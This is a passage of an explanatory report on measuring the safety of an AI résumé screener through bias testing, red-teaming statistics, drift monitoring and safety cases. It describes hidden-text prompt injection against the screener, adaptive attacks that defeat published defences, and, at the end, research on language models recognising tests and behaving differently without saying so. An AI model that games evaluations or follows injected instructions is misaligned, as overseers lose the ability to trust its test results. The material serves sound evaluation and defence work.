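| Success rate with 1 attempt | 1% | 1% |
| With 10 attempts | 10% | 1% |
| With 392 attempts | 98% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per goal could not tell these systems apart. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how the chance that an attempt succeeds varies between goals, and use that to predict the effect of more attempts. In their model, the share of goals that attackers have not achieved after N attempts per goal is proportional to N^(−α), where α is fitted to the test results. If attackers achieve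 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the remaining 40% shrinks to 40% × (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.4, or 16%, after 1,000 attempts, which gives a predicted success rate of 84%.

The method used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The prediction holds only for the same kinds of goals, attacker and judge. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from failures.

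Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attack methods can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. There is therefore no single answer to which method is stronger, or which system is safer, without a specified number of attempts.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. Over ten attempts, an attack that works half the time would score 99.9% if one success is enough and 0.1% if all ten must succeed. The one-success rule is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while the all-success rule measures how reliable the attack is. An applicant usually gets one application per job, so the employer should probably start with the one-attempt rate. If applicants can practise on a similar system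 at home, the employer would also need a rate for repeated attempts.

### Requests that break no policy

Even when two exercises count the same thing, the requests they use can make the measurement poor. The 160 requests in the resampling test were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, and the study that compiled them reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one where complying would clearly break the policy, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly harmless. Many asked whether the model could help with a prohibited task but didn't ask it to do the task.

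Including harmless questions in a red-team test inflates the attack success rate, because a model that answers them has not failed. The employer could make the same mistake by including merely boastful résumés in its list of attacks. If the screener gives one of them a high score, the cause may be ordinary self-promotion. That would be a fault in the screener, but a different one from following a hidden instruction.

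### Errors by the judge

Judges also make mistakes. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. If a is the true success rate with one attempt per goal, then

expected reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the true success rate is 5%. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 correctly counts 45 of those successes, but also counts 95 of the 950 failed attempts as successes. The reported rate is therefore 140 in 1,000, or 14%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are false. False positives outnumber true positives because failed attempts are much more common than successful ones.

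The same errors can hide an improvement. If a fix cuts the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 14% to 10.8%. A team that knows its judge's error rates can calculate the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the reported rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. In the first case, that gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 5%.

Correcting a comparison this way requires separate error rates for each system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

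Repeated attempts increase the effect of false positives on the success rate. Suppose a system never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If testers make 392 attempts per goal, count a goal as achieved when any attempt is flagged, and the judge's errors are independent, they will report a success rate of about 98%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that errors by automated judges distort attack success rates in practice. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 model responses to attacks and compared them with the verdicts of several automated judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. In one comparison, an attack that relies on very many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

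The sample was harder than usual because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would do better on a complete set of responses. But a reported success rate counts the flagged responses, so the result is still a good reason to check them by hand.

Some disagreements come from the definition of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. They also ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The resulting attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A researcher who labelled all the responses by hand found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a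 difference that was not significant.

Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. One reported success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, largely because it missed successful requests for misinformation from Llama 3. The other reported 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons as successes. The rate also depended on the pass mark. For one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The hand labels come from one person and the models are old, but the judges scored identical responses, so the models can't explain the differences between judges.

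### When the red team finds nothing

A system that shows no failures in testing can still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails on a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. For 300 attempts, (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. By Kaur's calculation, no failures in 520 attempts gives a bound of 0.57%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes almost 3,000 attempts.

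Calculating such a bound requires the number of attempts, which published results of zero don't always include. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and the figure for Google's Gemini was a count of challenges, each attempted 5 to 30 times. A reported "0%" may also be rounded, since one success in 250 attempts is 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

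The bound assumes that attempts are independent, but red-team attempts rarely are. The employer's claim from the first section was that none of 200 listed attacks succeeds within ten attempts. Testing this claim takes 2,000 attempts, which would give a bound of 0.15% if all were independent. But ten attempts at the same attack tend to have similar results. If all ten always had the same result, the test would contain only 200 independent attempts and the bound would be 1.5%.

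For cases in between, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 attempts are about as informative as 364 independent ones. The true number may be even lower, because many of the 200 attacks are probably variations on a few ideas.

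The bound also applies only to use that resembles the attempts, which formally must be a random sample of the situations the claim is about. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A clean result on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of safety in ordinary use. Because the queries came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

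### Attackers who adapt

Attackers search for attempts that work rather than choosing them at random. Suppose one in 10,000 ways of wording a résumé would fool the screener. A test of 300 randomly chosen wordings would find no failure 97% of the time. An applicant who learns something from each rejection can search for a wording that works and then share it. Every later applicant who uses it would succeed, so the screener's failure rate against attackers could approach 100% even though the red team's upper bound was 1%.

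Published defences have often failed in this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Red teams can also adapt, but this changes what counts as a trial. Kaur argues that a campaign of a hundred attempts by one tester, each based on the result of the last, is one trial, and that only a fresh campaign with a different tester or starting point counts as a second. If five independent testers all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next such tester succeeds is 45%.

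A failed campaign can be informative if it would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable system. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a vulnerable screener and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, and the employer initially thinks the screener is equally likely to be either. After one failed campaign, the probability that the screener is vulnerable drops from 50% to 10%. If the campaign would instead succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable screener, for example because the judge often counts failed attacks as successes, the probability drops only to 40%.

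Kaur chose these rates for illustration. A red team could estimate the first rate by running its campaign against a system it knows to be vulnerable, but Kaur says developers almost never report doing this. Even that estimate would be too high for a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

### Testers, instructions and budget

The choice of testers has a large effect on what an exercise finds. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a small number of skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. The researchers found five groups of attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and four of those groups each came entirely from a single participant. Without those four people, the organisers might never have learned about these weaknesses.

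The success rate also varies with the instructions given to the attacker. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them to name different harms in more or less detail, and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. These comparisons are weak evidence that the examples or definitions caused the differences, because the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

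The result for type of harm is firmer because Feffer and colleagues assigned the type themselves. Switching to a different type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different model. The assigned harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model being attacked. The experiment used no human testers, who might follow the same instructions less literally.

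The number of attempts can greatly change a success rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a test of 19 models using attacks selected from those that had succeeded in a competition. With one attempt, the attacks caused between 20% and 60% of the targeted harmful behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they caused nearly all of them in most models. A new red team would need more attempts, since these attacks were already known to work, but a report that gave only the one-attempt figure would have made these models look much safer than they were.

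### Discovery without measurement

Many red-teamers would reply that their job is to find problems, not to measure anything. *Comparison requires valid measurement* accepts this. It limits its argument to exercises that produce rates for comparison, and says that others serve as an "existence proof" by finding failures nobody had thought of. It also quotes Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can prepare the way for quantitative tests. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. They warn that a success rate describes a single session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it.

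Some of the weaknesses described above become advantages when the goal is to discover failures. Testers who differ widely in skill and approach make a success rate hard to interpret, but they are likely to find more kinds of failure. An automated judge with many false positives is tolerable if someone checks each reported failure before acting on it. The vendor can fix a confirmed failure without knowing whether it occurs in 1% or 5% of attempts.

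That reply no longer works once an organisation cites a lack of findings as evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources. An employer that announces "our red team found no way to manipulate the screener" invites applicants to conclude that manipulation is difficult. To assess that conclusion, applicants would need to know who the testers were, what they were told to try, how many attempts they made and how the judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

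The employer can avoid most of these difficulties by making only its narrower claim, that none of the 200 listed attacks succeeded in the test. An auditor with the list, the outputs and the judge's rule can check this without estimating anything.

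## Drift monitoring: what changes it detects and what it misses

A drift monitor can only reveal changes in what it records. The employer using the résumé screener can routinely record résumés, scores and decisions, but rarely finds out whether a decision was right.

### The monitoring loop

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and describe a basic design in which a monitor captures a model's inputs and predictions and calculates metrics from them. For the screener, the employer could repeat these steps every month:

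1. Fix a reference period, such as the first three months after approval, and keep its résumés, scores and decisions.
2. Collect a batch, such as this month's applications.
3. Compute a distance between the batch and the reference period, or an error rate if correct answers are available.
4. Compare the result with a threshold chosen beforehand.
5. Alert a named person if the result exceeds the threshold.
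6. Investigate the cause.
7. Act, for example by changing the cut-off, returning to an earlier version or suspending the screener.

The employer sets the reference period once and repeats the other steps. It must also decide in advance what to do after an alert. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops found it unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly.

The investigation is needed because an alert does not identify its cause. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit before a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. Similarly, if the vendor's software began to misread the dates in a new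 file format, applicants would appear to have less experience.

*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking too often produces repeated alerts about harmless fluctuations, while checking too rarely means real problems are found late. The number of cases also limits how often checks can run. An employer with 4,800 applications a year receives about 90 a week or 400 a month, and 90 is too few for some of the methods below.

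### Changes in inputs, in correct answers and in performance

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, separate two kinds of change with a basic rule of probability:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Here x is an input and y is the correct answer. For the screener, P(x) describes which résumés arrive, and P(y | x) is the chance that an applicant with a given résumé is qualified. Data drift is a change in P(x), and concept drift is a change in P(y | x), though some writers, including Tan and colleagues, use "concept drift" for both. Loss of performance means more mistakes than before. Either kind of drift can cause it, as can a change in the system itself, but data drift does not always do so.

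| | What changes | What the employer needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The mix of résumés | Old and new résumés |
| Concept drift | Which résumés deserve to advance | Old and new résumés with correct answers |
| Loss of performance | The share of wrong decisions | The screener's decisions with correct answers |

Correct answers may arrive late or never. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% and has to wait 12 months to see whether about five default. Even then the evidence is weak, because eight or more would default by chance about 13% of the time even if the 5% were right. The employer might wait six months for a manager's rating of each new supervisor, and would never get one for rejected applicants.

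Many organisations therefore monitor inputs and predictions as a substitute for performance. Tan and colleagues note that this cannot detect a change in P(y | x) alone. Better statistics would not help, because the recorded data look the same before and after the change.

Kanneganti and colleagues try to get closer to measuring performance by training a copy of a supplier's model on its inputs and outputs, then tracking changes in both. However, they define real drift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and *predictions*. Their method can therefore detect that a supplier's model has begun to behave differently, but not that the correct answers have changed while the inputs and the model stayed the same.

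### The population stability index

The most common measure of data drift in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. The tester divides a variable into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin with its share in the reference period:

PSI = sum over bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

"Expected" is the reference share, "actual" is the current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the employer sorts the scores for one job into three bands.

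| Score | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 50 to 69 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 70 or above | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no bin can contribute a negative amount, and the PSI is zero only if every share is unchanged. The PSI would also be 0.063 if the shares had moved in the opposite direction, so someone has to look at the bins to see which shares rose and which fell.

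Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute the usual thresholds to Lewis, who wrote a textbook on credit scoring. Under his rule, a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial change. Monitoring software often sets the upper threshold lower. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, for example, treats 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as severe.

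By either rule, the example's PSI of 0.063 indicates no substantial change. But if the cut-off is 70, the share of applicants who advance has risen from 20% to 30%, so recruiters have 50% more applicants to interview. If another tenth of applicants moved from the bottom band to the top, the PSI would be 0.24, which is "severe" under Minitab's thresholds and "small" under Lewis's.

The thresholds have little statistical basis. Yurdakul and Naranjo observe in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that banks, whose supervisors already require monitoring, use the thresholds without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss changes. According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), fixed thresholds indicate that a model needs rebuilding too often when samples are small and too rarely when they are large.

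### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare scores without sorting them into bins. For every possible score, the tester finds the share of applicants at or below it in each sample, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. In the example, the share below 50 fell from 50% to 40% and the share below 70 fell from 80% to 70%, a gap of 10 percentage points at both scores. As in the z-test for selection rates, the tester then calculates how likely it is that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With 400 applicants in each sample, a gap of 10 points is just significant at the 5% level. With 200 in each, the gap would have to be about 14 points to be significant.

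The test needs values with a natural order, so it suits scores and years of experience but not the website where applicants found the job. When samples are very large, it also detects trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.15% of the time, so the test reports drift, but hardly anyone would rebuild a model over such a small change.

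### Alarms when nothing has changed

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested how often five drift detectors raise false alarms. The detectors were PSI, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, two methods that compare all columns of the data together, and a classifier trained to tell new records from old ones. Singh used about 30,000 records from a standard dataset on adults' incomes, with 14 columns such as age. The batch for each of 30 simulated days was drawn at random from the same data that served as the reference, so there was no drift to find.

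PSI, with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, did worst. The alarm counts below are averages over five repetitions.

| Batch size | Average PSI expected without drift | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 |

The middle column follows from a result that Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, use to set thresholds. With B bins, a reference sample of n cases and a batch of m, the PSI without drift approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by 1/n + 1/m. Its average is therefore

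(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, a very large reference sample and a batch of 50, this is 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18. Chance alone almost takes the PSI to the threshold. Each bin should hold about five of the 50 cases but will often hold three or eight, and because every discrepancy adds to the PSI, the random errors cannot cancel out. (Minitab's page says that PSI tends to rise with sample size, but the part due to chance falls.)

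By this formula, a single column has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2 in a batch of 50. If any one of 14 independent columns can raise an alarm, the monitor will raise one almost every day, as Singh found. For batches of 100, the same calculation predicts about 7 days with alarms, but the table shows 29. The extra alarms probably come from columns with rare values, which leave some bins nearly empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu warn that the formula becomes unreliable when a bin's expected count is below five.

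Singh also tried a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to reduce false alarms. Singh reports a substantial reduction in the text, but the tables give identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction. The uncorrected counts are also surprisingly low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 15 of 30 days, but the table for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows at most 0.4. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction. Either way, the study doesn't show how much the correction helps. Its other results come from one dataset.

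A monitor must detect real changes as well as avoid false alarms. When Singh gradually shifted the ages by up to 20 years over ten days, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on 90% of those days and PSI on 84%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all columns together, had very few false alarms but never detected the shift.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu offer a firmer basis for choosing a batch size, because they derive the PSI threshold from the number of cases and check it by simulation. With at least 400 cases per sample, PSI gave false alarms in 3.9% to 5.4% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. When they shifted the average of a normally distributed variable by a quarter of its standard deviation, PSI detected the change 32% of the time with 200 cases per sample and 96% with 1,000. They recommend at least 400 cases per sample, which is a month of applications for the employer.

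A shift of that size gives a PSI of about 0.06 in very large samples, similar to the change in the example. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the threshold based on sample size is 0.034, which explains the high detection rate. The conventional threshold of 0.1 would usually miss the shift.

A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when a monitor runs often. Weekly checks would give two or three false alarms a year for a single column and about 26 for ten columns. The employer can reduce the number of false alarms by checking less often, watching fewer columns or using a stricter threshold, but each option makes the monitor slower or less likely to detect a real change.

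### A false alarm and a missed change in hiring

Suppose the employer advertises the warehouse supervisor job on a website for students. In the reference period, 30% of applicants had less than two years' experience, 40% had two to ten years and 30% had more. After the advert, the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, which gives a PSI of 0.38, well above every customary threshold. Recruiters then grade 100 of the new résumés without seeing the scores and agree with the screener on 87 of them, compared with 88 of 100 before the advert. The detector correctly identified a change in the inputs, but the alert is not evidence that screening got worse. Kanneganti and colleagues call this pseudo drift.

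Now suppose the warehouse installs robots, and a supervisor's main task becomes managing software rather than forklift drivers. Nobody updates the job description in the vendor's prompt. The same kinds of people apply, and the screener gives their résumés the same scores as before. The PSI stays near zero for both inputs and scores, but many applicants who would have suited the job before no longer do.

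The employer's fixed set of 500 résumés would not help either. Some of the decisions made at approval ought to have changed, so a perfect match with them would mean the tool was now getting those résumés wrong. Recruiters who know the new job could find the problem by grading a sample of recent résumés. A manager could also find it by noticing that new supervisors were struggling, though perhaps not for months.

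### When the supplier changes the model

The company that hosts the screener's language model can replace the model, or the software and hardware that run it, without changing the interface the vendor uses to send résumés.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared adjacent windows of 24 responses and flagged only very large jumps.

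They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of tracking. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

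The 37 changes remain unconfirmed because the providers have said nothing about them, and the method can't show whether any of them made the answers worse. One appears to have been a superficial change in how the system turns tokens into text. The strict rule for flagging a change probably missed smaller ones. The study also covers only endpoints that return probabilities, which made up 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway.

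Customers can partly protect themselves by version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of whatever the provider currently offers under a general name. This prevents an announced upgrade from reaching the screener before anyone has tested it, but it does not prevent faults in the software that runs the model. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's account of a botched update to that software in August 2025, which worsened some of Claude Opus 4.1's responses for 56.5 hours while the version number stayed the same.

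A vendor can also change the product around a pinned model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products and found that the interface for outside developers was unaffected. According to LeadDev, one change lowered the default amount of reasoning, another was a bug that made the model discard its earlier reasoning, and the third was an instruction that limited some responses to 25 words. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so users reported very different problems.

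A monitor that tests only the underlying model will not detect when the vendor rewrites the screener's prompt, so the employer has to test the finished screener.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

The employer can do this by sending its 500 stored résumés through the screener on a schedule. Because the inputs never change, any difference in the decisions must come from a change in the system or from random variation. As with name swaps, the employer should measure that variation by running the set several times on the day of approval. If about 10 decisions normally differ between runs, 20 differences are hard to explain by chance, even though 96% of the decisions still match, which meets the employer's claim of at least 95% agreement.

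High agreement can also hide a serious change for one group. Suppose the 500 résumés come from 250 men and 250 women, and at approval the screener advanced 125 of the men and 105 of the women, an impact ratio of 0.84. An updated model then rejects 20 of those 105 women and changes no other decisions. It still makes the same decision on 96% of the résumés, but the impact ratio has dropped to 0.68. The employer should therefore recalculate the selection rates after every run.

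Testing at this scale costs little. At the prices that Chauvin and colleagues use for GPT-4.1, a run of 500 résumés with 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output each would cost about $3.60. The cost rises quickly with larger or more frequent tests. Chauvin and colleagues also mention a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because of the $5 daily expense.

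A much cheaper check can run between full tests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. They send each candidate prompt three times, with the model's randomness setting as low as possible, and keep the prompts that produce different answers. A tiny change to the model can alter how often each token appears, so tracking those frequencies is a sensitive way to detect changes. The method needs only the model's ordinary output, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints. The vendor can use it to decide when to rerun the full set, but it doesn't show whether hiring decisions have changed.

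The researchers also cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A fault on that scale would affect about 80 of the 500 résumés in a rerun. If it reversed 20 of those 80 decisions, the screener would still pass the 95% test.

### Sampled human review

A fixed set of résumés gradually stops resembling those of current applicants, and testing on it cannot detect that the job has changed. To address both problems, the employer needs recruiters to grade a random sample of recent résumés, as they might for a bias test. The sample should include rejected applicants, whom recruiters otherwise never see, and the graders should not see the screener's score, which might influence them.

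Small samples often miss substantial declines. If recruiters grade 100 résumés before and 100 after a change, and the true rate of agreement with the screener falls from 88% to 78%, a significance test will detect the decline a little less than half the time. With 400 in each sample, it will detect the decline about 97% of the time, but recruiters would have to grade every application in a typical month.

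Rao and colleagues list this problem of scale among the barriers to monitoring, and their workshop participants asked how to combine human grading with grading by a language model. An automated grader could cover every résumé, but if it runs on a hosted model, the supplier can change that model too. The employer would then need a stored set of graded résumés to check the grader. Human graders also need to be kept up to date. If nobody tells the recruiters about the warehouse robots, they will keep approving the screener's outdated decisions.

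## What the results can and cannot show about safety

Bias testing gives the employer selection rates, red-teaming gives a log of attacks, and drift monitoring gives a series of monthly comparisons. These results are evidence about different things and go out of date at different speeds.

| | Bias testing | Red-teaming | Drift monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Do outcomes or errors differ between groups? | Can someone make the system fail? | Has anything changed since approval? |
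| What is sampled | Past applicants, or pairs of résumés with swapped names | Attacks that the testers think of | Recent résumés and decisions, plus a fixed test set |
| Output | Impact ratio, gaps in error rates | List of failures, attack success rate | Distance from a reference period, alerts |
| Strongest claim supported | In this version, these groups of applicants had similar outcomes | In this version, these attacks failed within this many attempts | The recorded quantities have moved no further than this |
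| Typical false comfort | "It is fair", including to groups nobody compared | "Nobody can manipulate it" | "It still works", although it never did or the job has changed |
| When the result goes out of date | When the applicants, the cut-off or the version changes | When attackers learn a new method or the version changes | When the next batch arrives |

If a red team finds a failure in version 2.1, that finding stays true of version 2.1, but a clean result becomes weaker evidence as attackers learn. Owotogbe and colleagues add that evidence about one kind of change doesn't carry over to others. A résumé screener that handles spelling mistakes may still fail on a new file format.

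### From three results to one claim

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The employer's main claim could be that version 2.1, with a cut-off of 70, is acceptably safe for choosing whom to interview for warehouse supervisor jobs over the next six months. That claim depends on at least six others.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
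|---|---|---|
| Women advance at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate | A ratio of 0.84 among 800 past applicants | Future applicants will resemble past ones |
| Applicants cannot get an undeserved high score | None of 200 listed attacks succeeded within ten attempts | Applicants will not find other attacks, and the judge missed no successes |
| The screener works as well as it did at approval | At least 95% of decisions on 500 stored résumés are unchanged | The decisions were right at approval, and the job is the same |
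| The employer has thought of every serious harm | **No test result** | The people who drew up the list knew enough about the applicants |
| Recruiters use the scores as intended | **No test result** | Recruiters follow their instructions |
| The remaining failures are mild and rare enough to accept | **No test result** | The person who decides this has weighed the applicants' interests |

Even the first sub-claim needs more data, because the interval around the ratio of 0.84 extends below 0.80. The last three need a different kind of support.

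Tests cover only the harms that someone has listed. Comparing results for women and men would not reveal that the vendor's software garbles an unusual page layout that some blind applicants use. The employer can extend its list by talking to applicants and disability groups, but it cannot test whether the list is complete.

The three activities also don't measure how recruiters use the score. Recruiters might treat an 82 as clearly better than a 79, or stop reading the résumés, without changing any test result. The employer could study this separately by showing recruiters the same résumés with different scores and counting how often their choices follow the score.

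Whether the remaining failures are acceptable depends on how severe they are and on the alternative. If the screener wrongly rejects 50 qualified applicants a year, that may be an improvement on recruiters who wrongly rejected 80, but not on recruiters who wrongly rejected 20. A failure rate doesn't include this comparison, so someone at the employer has to make it and take responsibility for it.

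### Using one activity to update another

The results are more useful when each activity can prompt work in the others. Suppose the screener advances 70% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, whatever their sex. At approval, half of the men and half of the women are experienced, so both groups have a selection rate of 45% and the impact ratio is 1. The employer then advertises on a website for students, which attracts many young women, and now only a fifth of female applicants are experienced. The women's selection rate falls to 30% and the impact ratio to 0.67, although the screener has not changed.

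A drift monitor would report that applicants have less experience than before, but it would not calculate the new ratio. The employer should therefore repeat the bias test after such an alert.

The employer should likewise monitor for faults found by red-teaming. If hidden white text once fooled the screener and the vendor has fixed the fault, the employer can add several résumés with hidden text to its stored set. The next rerun will then show whether a later update has undone the fix. The employer can also search incoming résumés for hidden text to see how often real applicants try the attack.

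### Why three passes do not multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of bias testing, red-teaming and drift monitoring gives the chance that all three miss a serious fault only if they all look for that fault and make their errors independently. Under those conditions, if each has a 20% chance of missing the fault, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

The three methods are mostly used to find different faults, and the safety case holds only if every sub-claim is true. If the employer is 95% sure of each of the three tested sub-claims, and its doubts are independent, it can be only 86% sure that all three are true. If it is also 90% sure of each of the three untested sub-claims, its confidence in all six drops to just over 62%.

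When the activities do look for the same fault, they may share a source of error. Suppose the screener marks down anyone who has taken a career break, and the employer uses one language model to grade who is qualified. The bias test uses those grades to calculate error rates, the red team uses them to decide which scores are undeserved, and the monitor uses them to check recent decisions. With a sound grader, each activity independently has a 20% chance of missing the fault. But there is also a 10% chance that the grader has the same prejudice as the screener, and then all three miss it:

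chance that all three miss the fault = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 ≈ 11%

One activity alone would miss the fault 28% of the time, so adding the other two helps. But more tests with the same grader could never reduce the employer's chance of missing it below 10%. Having recruiters regrade a sample would help more, provided they don't also share the prejudice.

Shared data cause the same problem. If the employer's bias-test sample, the red team's starting résumés and the 500 stored résumés all come from one year's applications, all three will lack any kind of applicant who was missing that year.

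### Systems that recognise a test

All the tests before release also assume that the screener treats test résumés the same way as real ones, which may not hold if the screener is a language model that can distinguish between them.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest among their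 company's models.

Those scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't show whether a model notices a test unprompted or acts differently when it does. Models also don't reliably mention that they have noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. An auditor who only searches the output for remarks about being tested could easily miss a model that has noticed the test.

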